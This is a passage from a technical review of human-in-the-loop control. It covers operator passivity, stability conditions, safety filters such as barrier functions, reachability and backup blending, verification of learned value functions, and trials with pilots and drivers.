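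In *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli (2013) added up force times velocity directly. Their subject, a 29-year-old man, either relaxed or followed a dot that jumped 5 millimetres away and back 16 times per trial.

| Experiment | Task | Passive trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Relax | 5 of 5 |
| Dyck and colleagues | Hold still against 5 N | 3 of 5 |
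| Dyck and colleagues | Hold still against 2 N | 0 of 5 |
| Jazayeri and colleagues | Relax | 5 of 5 |
| Jazayeri and colleagues | Follow a dot | 0 of 4 |

The weaker push produced the clearer failure because of reaction time. The subject could not respond for about 150 milliseconds, and during that time his arm absorbed energy as the robot displaced it. He then used energy to move his hand back. A 5-newton push displaced the hand quickly enough that, in most trials, his arm absorbed more energy than he used to move it back, but a 2-newton push did not.

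Even the result for the relaxed trials depends on treating the non-springlike part of the stiffness as measurement error, as Dyck and colleagues did, like Hogan before them. When they tested real springs on the same robot, the non-springlike part stayed below 5%, but for the arm it was often far higher. If anything above 5% counts as real, only two of the 15 trials were passive, so at least three of the five relaxed trials were not.

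Each experiment tested only one man, so the counts are weak evidence about people in general. The two tasks also differ in how much they threaten the stability argument. Someone following a dot has to supply energy to move the handle. If the intended push does not depend on the handle's movement, engineers can treat it as an outside force, and a damped, passive device responds to a limited push with limited speed. The subject who held still was responding to the handle's movement, so his energy entered through the feedback loop, where it can sustain an oscillation.

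A stability guarantee can allow for a limited shortage of passivity in the operator. Roberts and colleagues prove that if the operator can behave like negative damping of up to η, the device needs exactly η more physical damping than it would with a passive operator. Jazayeri and colleagues similarly extend a standard test for remote manipulators. The designer subtracts the shortage from the machine's resistance at the operator's end, then applies the usual test. Their subject's shortage while following the dot was about 27 (in N·s/m, by their definition). Covering all of it would raise the damping required for the virtual wall from 0.5 to nearly 28 N·s/m. This is probably too cautious, because part of the shortage came from intended movement rather than feedback, but it suggests that the operator can add more to the required damping than sampling does.

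Other researchers have applied the idea to operators who receive no force feedback, since the inequality can be used for any matching input and output, whether or not their product is physical energy. Atman, Hatanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Synchronization For Semi-Autonomous Robotic Swarm With A Passivity-Short Human Operator*, proved that one person could bring a group of robots to a common motion despite the operator's shortage of passivity, and demonstrated the system on hardware. A related user study, *On Passivity-Shortage of Human Operators for A Class of Semi-autonomous Robotic Swarms*, states the assumption that the operator's "thought process is a passivity-short system". Hatanaka, Mochizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Human Modeling and Passivity Analysis for Semi-Autonomous Multi-Robot Navigation in Three Dimensions*, studied designs based on full passivity and designs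 based on a shortage of it.

The largest of these tests with a published count had 12 subjects. In *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation*, Black and Salcudean (2025) studied a system in which a distant expert moves a virtual ultrasound probe and a novice, who sees it through a headset, follows it with a real probe. Each novice tracked computer-generated movements for six minutes, and all 12 were passive throughout. Passivity here compares the novice's velocity with the virtual probe's, so it means roughly that the novice lagged by less than a quarter of a cycle.

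Black and Salcudean's fitted model remains passive up to 4.6 cycles per second, but the test movements only reached about 0.63. The model, a mass on a damped spring, also omits reaction delay. A pure delay of 0.2 seconds would by itself cause a quarter-cycle lag at 1.25 cycles per second. The finding is therefore good evidence for slow work such as ultrasound but weak evidence for faster work.

In some tasks, stability depends on human behavior that the energy argument leaves out. In *Involuntary Stabilization in Discrete-Event Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Muramatsu, Itaguchi and Katsura (2022) studied people who exchanged forces with a robot by finger, wrist or foot. People reproduce a force with an involuntary bias, and this bias determined whether the exchange converged on an equilibrium or moved away from it.

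The machine can also lose its passivity, particularly when it infers what the person wants. *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024) describes a robot that stiffens as its estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. Stiffening a spring that is already stretched adds energy. For example, going from 100 to 200 N/m at a stretch of 10 centimetres adds half a joule. The robot can therefore stop being passive for a short time while its estimate becomes more certain. The designers accept this because they want the robot to lead when its estimate is certain.

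Passivity also does not keep a machine out of forbidden regions. In a demonstration in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020), a person pushed a robot arm outside its permitted region. The controller stayed passive and brought the arm back stably. If the region's edge had been a patient's artery, the arm would have hit it before returning.

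### Offering a choice of commands

Many operators type a setting or choose an option rather than exchange forces with a machine. In *Weak Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, Inoue and Gupta designed a controller that gives these operators a set of commands, any of which keeps the loop stable. The set might contain every command within 20% of the controller's nominal command.

Write the process's output as y = P(u) + w, where P(u) is its response to the chosen command u and w is a disturbance. The controller sees which command the person chose and uses a model of the process to remove that command's effect from the measurement. For a target r, its preferred command is

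v = C(r − y + P(u)) = C(r − w),

where C is a fixed rule. The chosen command u has dropped out, so the next set of options does not depend on the person's last choice. The person still affects the process, but that effect no longer travels round the loop. If P and C are each stable, the whole system is stable whatever the person chooses from the set.

This approach requires no assumptions about the operator's skill, aims or energy, but the process must be stable by itself. The water tank is not, since a valve left slightly too far open would eventually flood it, so an engineer would first have to add an automatic level controller. The model must also match the process. If it does not, part of each choice feeds back into the next set of options, and stability then depends on how large the error is.

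Inoue and Gupta also assume that people choose quickly compared with how fast the process changes. Their proof suggests that a late choice would harm performance before stability, because the options would still not depend on that choice.

They tested the method only in simulation, with three commands and an optimising program in place of the people. A steady disturbance would have shifted the output by 3.5 units without control. Strict control removed the shift, while weak control kept it within the designer's limit of 0.2 and lowered the decision-makers' costs. When the controller also learned which choices they preferred and adjusted the set of choices to suit them, their costs fell further with the limit unchanged. The limit applied only to the value where the output settled, so the output could have passed through values that counted as failures before it got there.

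### When commands travel over a wireless link

A wireless link can lose messages as well as delay them, so the operator's commands may take effect at irregular intervals. Pang, Liu and colleagues, in *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, derive a stability condition for a process that a machine corrects at every time step and a person corrects now and then. They do not model how the person chooses a command. Instead they assume a limit on how much the deviation, by some suitable measure, can grow or shrink in one step. With no lost messages, the process is stable on average if

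E[ g^L ] · h < 1.

Here g is the growth factor when only the machine acts, h is the growth factor when the person's command also arrives, L is the random number of steps between the person's commands, and E means the average. When messages can be lost, g and h become weighted averages that include steps when the machine's command doesn't arrive.

Suppose the deviation grows by 1% per step when the machine runs alone. If the operator acts every 20 steps, each intervention must cut the deviation to below 82% of its size. If a tired operator acts every 70 steps, each intervention must cut it to below 50%. Irregular gaps make the requirement stricter. If gaps of 10 and 130 steps are equally likely, the average is still 70, but each intervention must cut the deviation to below 42%, because the deviation grows disproportionately during the long gaps.

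The condition needs no equation for the operator because h represents the operator's competence, but someone still has to estimate h. The condition also treats the operator's lag mainly as waiting time. It assumes that a command shrinks the present deviation by the same factor, however old the reading the operator acted on. A correction that arrives half an oscillation late violates this assumption, and such corrections destabilise the loop in the crossover model. Pang and colleagues report that an experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart supported their theory.

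Their definition of stability requires the expected deviation, summed over all time, to be finite. This condition applies to the average over many runs, so the pole may still fall in any single run.

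## How can a system be kept safe whatever the operator commands?

Neither passivity nor stability on average guarantees that every run will avoid failure. To provide that guarantee, engineers often add a safety filter between the operator and the actuators. The filter passes safe commands and alters any that would lead to failure. Proving that the system is safe requires a model of the machine but not of the operator, because the filter alters even the worst possible command before it reaches the machine.

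### Keeping a way out

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the car is only 35 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s even under full braking. A filter therefore has to keep the car in states from which some command can still avoid the wall, because a filter that only checked for contact would act too late.

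A controlled invariant set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some available command keeps the process in the set. Unlike an ordinary invariant set, it requires only that such a command exist, so the filter must ensure that the process receives one. If unknown disturbances also act on the process, the robust version of the definition requires a command that keeps the process in the set under every disturbance within stated bounds.

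Combining two controlled invariant sets gives another one, so there is a largest such set, which engineers call the maximal safe set or viability kernel. It contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. For the car, it consists of the states in which

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

Let h be the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. No filter can protect a car outside the set of states where h is at least zero, and a filter that protects a smaller set will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

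### Overriding at the last moment

Engineers can compute the largest safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. They choose a margin g(x) that is negative in failure states, such as the car's distance from the wall. They then work out the smallest margin that the process would ever reach if it received the best possible commands from now on. For a process that moves in steps from x to f(x, u), Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write this value function as

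V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The value V(x) of a state x is the smaller of its present margin and the best value available at the next step. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. For the car, the best command is full braking, so V is the same as h.

A last-moment override leaves the operator's command unchanged while V is positive and substitutes the best command when V reaches zero. At 20 m/s, the driver can accelerate freely with 41 metres left, but the override applies full braking at 40. This gives the operator as much freedom as safety allows, but the switch is abrupt, and the substituted command doesn't take into account what the operator was trying to do.

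The computer also has to intervene in time. Suppose it checks V every tenth of a second and finds the car 40.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with the driver accelerating at 5 m/s². V is positive, so the computer allows the command. By the next check, the car is 38.5 metres from the wall at 20.5 m/s and needs 42 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it will hit the wall at about 6 m/s. The computer can prevent this by checking the state that a command would lead to, instead of the present state.

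The main obstacle is computing V. The usual method stores its value at every point of a grid. According to Oh and colleagues, the best such methods can handle at most about six continuous state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion entries.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function limits how fast the process may approach the edge of the safe set. The condition is

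ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The further inside the set the process is, the faster h may fall. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) states the theorem behind this method. If a controller satisfies the condition throughout the safe set, and its commands do not change infinitely steeply with the state, a process that starts in the set stays there. It stays because h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

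For the car, d falls at the rate v, and the acceleration command u changes the speed. Differentiating h gives ḣ = −v − v·u/a, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Take v = 20 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. At 60 metres, h is 20 and the limit is zero, so the driver may hold speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. The filter passes the driver's command unchanged if it meets the limit, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. With several controls, such as steering and brakes, a computer finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second.

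α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 4, the driver may accelerate until 45 metres from the wall. Larger values make the filter intervene later, closer to a last-moment override.

The method works here because full braking always satisfies the condition. A less careful choice of h can require more braking than the car can provide. For example, a designer might set h = d, the distance itself. The acceleration command does not appear in the rate of change of d, so the designer has to apply the barrier condition twice, once to d and once to the resulting limit on speed. Moon and colleagues do this in an example that, for simplicity, sets no limits on the command. With their constants, a car travelling at 20 m/s only 4.4 metres from the wall would count as safe, but the condition would require braking of 90 m/s², 18 times what this car's brakes can provide. A barrier function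 is therefore valid only if the real actuators can satisfy its condition everywhere in the safe set, which the designer has to check.

### Computing the set in advance

Another approach does the difficult work before the machine is in use. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, model the process as

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + E·w(k),

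where k counts time steps, A, B and E are fixed matrices, and w is an unknown disturbance within known bounds. They compute a robust controlled invariant set S in advance. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the operator's that keeps the next state in S for every possible disturbance.

S is defined so that, from any state in S, at least one command keeps the next state in S. If the filter applies such a command, another will be available at the next step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It lets the filter protect the system indefinitely while checking only one step ahead.

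Allowing for disturbances makes the set smaller. If the road may slope down towards the wall by up to about 6 degrees, which reduces the braking deceleration by roughly 1 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 metres. The filter has to keep that distance even on a level road.

The model must also be linear, and the set must have flat faces. Obstacles complicate this because the free space around them is not convex, so a straight line between two safe points can pass through an obstacle. Chaubey and colleagues compute a separate set for each side of an obstacle, and the optimiser selects one at each step. In the worst case, the time to solve such a problem grows exponentially with the number of choices, but looking only one step ahead keeps it manageable.

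### Blending with a backup manoeuvre

When the controls have limits, finding an invariant set for a complicated machine can be very hard, and designing one manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe is often easier. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre for an F-16 fighter. Their model of the aircraft has eight state variables, which is too many to compute an invariant set on a grid.

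The filter repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits throughout and reaches a small set known to be safe, the present state counts as safe. The theorem requires the backup controller to keep the process in that small set once it arrives. The larger set of states from which the manoeuvre succeeds is then controlled invariant, although the filter never computes this set explicitly.

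Let hI be the smallest safety margin found along the simulated manoeuvre, including the margin by which it ends inside the small set. Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · operator's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−β·hI).

At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Further inside, λ falls towards zero at a rate set by β. Singletary and colleagues prove that the process stays in the set whatever the operator commands. The computer does not need to solve an optimisation problem or work out how hI changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

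For the car, the backup is full braking, and hI is again h. The table shows the acceleration each filter would allow at 20 m/s if the driver demanded 5 m/s². These values are for no disturbance, a 0.1-second step for the precomputed set, α = 1 per second and β = 0.1 per metre. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Distance to wall | Last-moment override | Barrier condition | Precomputed set | Blending |
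|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 60 m | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 50 m | 5 | −2.5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 42 m | 5 | −4.5 | 0 | −3.2 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Blending also changes commands that were already safe. A driver braking at 3 m/s² at 50 metres satisfies the barrier condition, but blending raises the braking to 3.7 m/s². Blending can also make opposing commands cancel out. If the operator steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal mix goes straight ahead. The car still misses the tree, because the backup's share grows to 100% before the car reaches the edge of the safe set, but the operator may find the response hard to understand.

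The backup manoeuvre limits the size of the protected set. If the car's backup were gentle braking at 3 m/s², it would need 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the filter would treat a 60-metre gap as unsafe. The simulation must also run long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds at full braking, so with a three-second simulation the filter would treat that speed as unsafe even on an empty road.

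Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify a more general source of unnecessary intervention. Backup-based filters usually test whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe, not whether the operator's own course would be. For example, a car approaching a railway crossing might have braking as its backup. Just before the rails, driving on for a moment and then braking would leave the car on the track. Model predictive shielding tests only that plan, so it would stop the car short of every crossing. Another method, gatekeeper, also tests plans that brake later. It lets the car cross because the car could brake safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the operator's command unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does.

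That advantage depends on knowing what the operator will command up to the switch. A program can supply its future commands, but a driver crossing the rails might stop to look at a map. The filter would then have to predict what the driver will do or carry out the crossing itself.

### What delay and error cost

All four filters need the process to start inside the protected set, actuators strong enough to carry out the chosen command, accurate measurements, and a model that is correct to within a known disturbance. Each condition can fail for the car:

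- Another vehicle cuts in and stops 35 metres ahead. The car is now outside the safe set, and no filter can prevent the collision.
- The sensors show the car going 0.5 m/s slower than it is and the wall one metre further away. Full braking then begins about three metres too late.
- The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s, the car travels four metres in that time, so full braking must begin at 44 metres. A last-moment override that ignored the delay would let the car hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

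Moon and colleagues address the case in which the process has already left the safe set. They define a preferred safe distance and a closer limit that the process must never cross, and design a single condition that corrects the process more strongly as it nears the closer limit. They call this "graceful" safety, because a breach of the preferred distance does not become a collision. The condition can't help the car at 35 metres, because the car's brakes are too weak for any such condition to work.

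Delay has a standard remedy, which is to apply the filter to a prediction. The computer works out where the process will be when the new command takes effect, using the present state and the commands already on their way. If the car holds its speed, the margin becomes

d − vτ − v²/(2a),

where τ is the delay. With τ = 0.2 seconds, the barrier filter requires braking of 1 m/s² at 60 metres, where it previously required none, and 3.5 m/s² at 50. If the driver has been accelerating at 3 m/s² and the filter let those commands through, the last 0.2 seconds of acceleration are still to come. Full braking then has to begin at 46.5 metres.

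*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that a filter applied to the predicted state keeps the process safe. Besides the usual assumptions, the prediction must be accurate, and the commands already on their way when the filter starts must not cause a failure. If the prediction is somewhat wrong, the process stays within a larger set of states, which may include some the designer wanted to exclude.

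Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) write in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that delay can make a controller respond too late and then too strongly, breaking the limits on the state and the actuators. They derive a condition under which a filter can keep the system within both sets of limits, and test it on an adaptive cruise control example. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) combines prediction with an allowance for disturbances to control the speed of an automated truck. This performed better than ignoring the delay or treating it as another disturbance.

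Only delays in the machine matter to a safety filter's proof. The operator's reaction time strongly affects stability, but the proof does not include it because the filter checks a late command like any other.

### Checking a value function that a network has learned

Neural networks can approximate V for machines too complicated for a grid. Oh and colleagues trained one for a racing simulator, where the filter receives 133 numbers at each step. The network learned by trial and error from more than 12 million steps of simulated driving, without equations for the car.

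The theorem does not automatically apply to an approximation. Suppose a network gives the right value for the braking car at most speeds but is two metres too optimistic near 20 m/s. At 20 m/s and 39 metres, it gives V = 1, so a filter would let the driver carry on, although the car can no longer stop in time. Testing may miss the error if few runs pass through that speed and distance. Oh and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, and they leave checking its validity to other methods.

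The check does not have to show that the network matches the true V. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, need only two conditions. With positive values meaning safe, they are:

1. Every state to which the network gives a value of zero or more is free of failure.
2. From every such state, the backup controller leads to a next state whose value is also zero or more.

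Together, these conditions make the set of approved states invariant under the backup controller. A network that is too pessimistic can satisfy them, and the only drawback is a smaller set. The optimistic network above fails the second condition because the network's value drops from 1 to −1 as the car brakes from 20 m/s into the range where the network is accurate.

Both conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so sampling cannot prove them. A verifier instead calculates bounds that hold over a whole region. Suppose it has to show that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Since x² is never below the line x − 0.25, the expression is at least (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05 everywhere in the range. Bounding each term separately would be too weak, because x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, which only shows that the total is at least −0.7.

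*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that bounds each operation in a network with straight lines and combines the results into one lower bound. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout the region. If not, the software cuts the region into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit more closely, and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

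The software can also check a barrier function against the limits of the actuators. Li and colleagues use the fact that, for many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the command. The most favourable command is then always at a corner of the permitted range, so the software needs to try only the corners. For the braking car, the corners are full acceleration and full braking, and full braking always satisfies the condition.

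Clement and colleagues build the check into training. They search for regions where either condition fails, retrain the network on examples from those regions, and call an exact solver when they find no more. They obtained verified networks for five simulated systems with two to six state variables. The final check took about 3 to 70 seconds on average. For a pendulum, the verified set contained 97% of the states that were safe under the backup controller in simulation. For a pole balanced on a cart, it contained only 45%, so a filter would treat more than half of the safe states as unsafe.

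Their proof also assumes that a second neural network, standing in for the machine under its backup controller, matches the machine exactly throughout the verified set. They suggest adding a margin to cover any difference, but did not include one. Their systems are also much smaller than the racing simulator. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) proposes conditions for networks that rate a state and a command together, as Oh and colleagues' network does. Such networks are harder to verify because they have more inputs.

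In a more realistic simulation, Clement and colleagues tested the verified filter on a small racing car with an automatic driver, steering delay and disturbances. The car collided in all five runs without the filter and in none with it. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average, and a human driver overruled that often might reasonably doubt that they were in control. They also made the car brake if its predicted state left the verified set, which the theorem rules out only if the car matches the model.

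### Why a safe process can still oscillate

A system that is proven safe can still oscillate inside the safe set. A filter would not have needed to change the commands of the operator whose water tank cycled without spilling.

A filter can also make a loop oscillate when it would otherwise settle, because the filter's interventions depend on the state and so add another feedback path. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) studied one of the simplest cases, with two state variables, a stable linear controller and one straight safety boundary. Even in this case, the filtered process can oscillate or diverge without crossing the boundary.

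In one example, a barrier filter adds steering to keep a car's sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, below 2 degrees on one side. Without the filter, the car is stable at every speed. But while the filter is holding the sideslip near its limit, it uses the steering only for that, so nothing controls how fast the car turns. The turning rate settles by itself below 12.9 m/s but can grow above that speed.

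At 10 m/s, the filtered car always returns to driving straight. At 30 m/s, a car that starts with no sideslip recovers only if its initial turning rate is between 5 degrees per second in one direction and 29 in the other. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip within 2 degrees by steering harder and harder as the car turns faster. The model puts no limit on the steering, but a real car's wheels would reach their stops, and the safety guarantee would then fail as well.

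In a process with three state variables, a filter can cause lasting oscillation even if the process is stable both when the filter is acting and when it isn't. Kiss and colleagues give an example in which almost every starting point they tried led to a steady cycle. Switching between the two modes sustains the oscillation, so testing each mode separately would not reveal it.

A filtered process can also get stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can create new resting points on the boundary of the safe set, where its correction cancels the controller's push towards the target. Some of these points attract the process from nearby. Changing α does not remove or move them, because α has no effect when h is zero.

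These results use a fixed controller in place of the operator. A person adds delay and may push harder when the machine stops responding as expected. Blending is a particular concern because it reduces the operator's share of the command near the boundary and restores it further inside. In the car example, the driver's share is 63% at 50 metres and 98% at 80. An operator who has learned to make larger movements near the boundary may overcorrect when their share increases again, as pilots can when a flight control system changes its response. Trials with people are needed to find out how often this happens.

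Designers can add a stability requirement to the filter. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) does this for filters that plan a short safe path at every step. Depending on the version, the process either stays within a bounded distance of its target or converges to it. The paper demonstrates the method on a driver-assistance task. But a filter that guarantees convergence must reject safe commands that would keep the process from settling, so it restricts the operator more than safety alone requires.

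## What did trials of safety filters with human operators find?

Trials with people show how operators react to safety filters and how well the filters work on machines that never exactly match their models. In trials published in 2025 and 2026, researchers tested filters with a fighter pilot, drivers on test tracks and about 160 people using simulators.

### Deliberate attempts to break the limits

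Singletary and colleagues tested their blending filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to try out new flight software. AI can fly this aircraft by itself, but a human pilot had the controls in these tests. The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped to run them, and the team completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In many of the test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break a limit.

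| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, demanding far more than 4 g | Overshot the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed at the ceiling, then at the floor | Stayed within both, with some bouncing |
| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | Turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
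| Boundary, altitude floor and load factor together | Attacked the limits several times in ten minutes | Kept to the boundary and the floor; slightly overshot the load factor |

Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 test points as successes. The overshoots occurred because, to simplify the design, the filter restricted the load factor that the computer commanded, not the load factor itself. In the designers' model, the aircraft approaches a commanded value smoothly and never passes it, so restricting the command would have been enough. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and briefly goes past the value. A slightly tighter limit on the command, or a better model of the actuators, could have removed the overshoots.

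A lane-keeping test shows how a margin absorbs this sort of error. In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) used a control barrier function to filter a driver's steering. The driver tried to steer a 1.8-metre-wide test car out of a 3.5-metre-wide lane at 6, 8 and 10 metres per second. The lane existed only in the computer, so the driver could sense its edges only from the filter's response.

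The car turned slightly later than the model predicted, probably because the steering and tyres flexed, so it left the computed safe set in places. It stayed in the lane because the designers had used an ellipse that fitted inside the true safe set with a margin. Sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², and the driver got control back without a jolt. Vörös and colleagues say that higher speeds would require a model that includes the tyres and the flexing of the steering.

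Some operators need to work in conditions where the machine is unstable. A skilled driver can hold a drift, in which the car slides partly sideways and would spin if the driver stopped correcting. Ordinary stability control prevents drifting by keeping the car in states where it is stable without correction. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the safe set as combinations of sideslip and turning rate from which the car can still recover, so the driver may drift within that set.

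Dallas and colleagues tested this filter with a driver on a closed course, in the car that Vörös and colleagues used. The car's computer imitated a slippery road by controlling all four wheels separately. They report that the filter kept the car in a recoverable state even in extreme drifts, including a figure of eight. The filter could break the barrier condition at a penalty, so that the computer would always find a solution and could cope with uncertainty. The strict proof doesn't cover commands that break the condition.

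Even when a safety filter makes only the smallest change needed to keep a car safe, it can alter the driver's commands a lot. In a simulation by Dallas and colleagues, the driver started a drift with too much power and too little steering against the slide. The filter removed up to 678 of the 856 newton-metres of torque the driver demanded. It also changed the steering by the equivalent of 1.8 turns of the steering wheel.

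Chaubey and colleagues had 66 people guide a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick that set its acceleration. Nobody collided with anything while the filter was on. This result was almost certain because the simulated robot obeyed the same equations used to compute the safe set. It is good evidence that the software worked, but it does not test whether those equations accurately describe a real robot.

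Their small test on a real robot arm was more demanding. An operator steered a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide, which left 6.5 millimetres on each side. The researchers reserved 3 millimetres for the measured combined effect of noise, delay and modelling error. They ran five trials and report that the arm stayed clear of the walls.

### Oscillation near a limit

The F-16 bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor. Because the backup controller's share of the command, λ, depends on the safety margin, a cycle can develop:

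1. The aircraft sinks towards the floor, λ rises, and the backup command outweighs the pilot's push.
2. The nose comes up and the safety margin grows.
3. λ falls, more of the pilot's push gets through, and the aircraft sinks again.

Singletary and colleagues attribute the oscillation to these swings in λ. Level flight requires 1 g, which a certain mixture of the pilot's and backup's commands would produce. For example, if the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup 1.5 g, equal shares give 1 g. But a change in load factor takes time to affect altitude, so the aircraft can overshoot this balance point in both directions.

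The blending formula also gives the strength of the filter's reaction. Let p be the pilot's command, in g. Near the balance point, if the safety margin falls by a small amount Δh and the backup's own command stays the same, the mixed command rises by about

β · (1 − p) · Δh,

where β is the constant that sets how quickly the backup's share fades away from the limit. The factor β(1 − p) is the gain of the feedback path that the filter adds. A pilot who demands 0 g instead of 0.5 g doubles it. An operator who responds to the machine's resistance by pushing harder therefore makes this kind of oscillation more likely.

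Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by taking more authority from the pilot near the limit or by using a stronger backup manoeuvre. A smaller β would lower the gain and give the backup a larger share at any given margin, but it would also make the filter intervene further from the floor, and they thought it already intervened too early there. They decided that keeping the pilot's authority near the limits mattered more than removing the oscillation. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control.

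That was a reasonable choice for a mild oscillation thousands of feet above the ground, but it could be a poor one for a pilot trying to fly precisely at the edge of the safe set. The VISTA pilot was pushing against the floor on instruction, not trying to hold an exact height. A pilot trying to hold one would probably react to each bounce after a delay, which could make the motion grow. The F-14's refuelling oscillation appeared only when pilots began aiming to within inches, so tests with a steady push could miss a similar problem.

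Shared control can also reduce overshoot. In *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), a driver swerved a full-size electric car around an obstacle. The controller reduced the steering partway through the swerve and helped straighten the car. The car turned more smoothly than under human control alone, did not overshoot, and travelled 4.5 metres further in six seconds.

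However, the comparison run used driver inputs matched to those from the assisted run. Nobody was responding to the unassisted car, so any overshoot went uncorrected. A driver in a closed loop might have steered differently, and the test can't show whether the result would have been better or worse.

### Gentle and abrupt interventions

Oh and colleagues compared a smooth barrier filter with a last-moment override in a racing simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and an opposing car. They divided 83 volunteers into three groups with similar driving experience. In the main session, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the override and 25 with no assistance.

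Everyone drove for five minutes without assistance, then for ten minutes in the main session, then for another five minutes without assistance. Before the main session, the researchers told all three groups that they might receive help from AI. This made it less likely that any difference between the groups came merely from believing they had an assistant.

The smooth filter intervened more often than the override (30.3% of the time versus 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). The smooth filter also produced less jerky driving. Oh and colleagues had expected this because the filter's commands stay close to the driver's own, and people are limited in how fast they can turn a wheel or press a pedal.

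A failure meant leaving the track or touching the other car. With the smooth filter, the failure rate stayed near zero and was significantly lower than for unassisted drivers. The difference in failure rate between the two filters was not statistically significant. Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how close the car was to failure, so the study mainly compares how they intervened.

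Collisions alone did not differ significantly between the groups. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they had trained the network to treat the opponent as an ordinary part of the surroundings, not as an adversary. A filter that guarded against an opponent who might swerve into the driver at any moment would have made overtaking impossible. Second, participants often overtook in unsuitable places and went off the track before they could hit anything, which may have kept collisions low among unassisted drivers.

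The smoothness also depended on how fast the filter let the safety value fall, which was at most 30% per step, at 30 steps a second. This limit corresponds to an α of about 11 per second in the barrier condition, so the filter intervened much later than one with the α of 1 or 4 used for the braking car. Oh and colleagues chose the limit by trying it themselves. They then tested ten limits with an automatic driver and found that lower limits made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more.

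### Combining two safe commands

Mixing two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot's gripper has to pass a post 10 centimetres wide. The operator aims 8 centimetres to the left of the post's centre, and an automatic assistant aims 8 centimetres to the right. Both paths are clear, but mixing them makes the gripper hit the post when the assistant's share is between about 19% and 81%.

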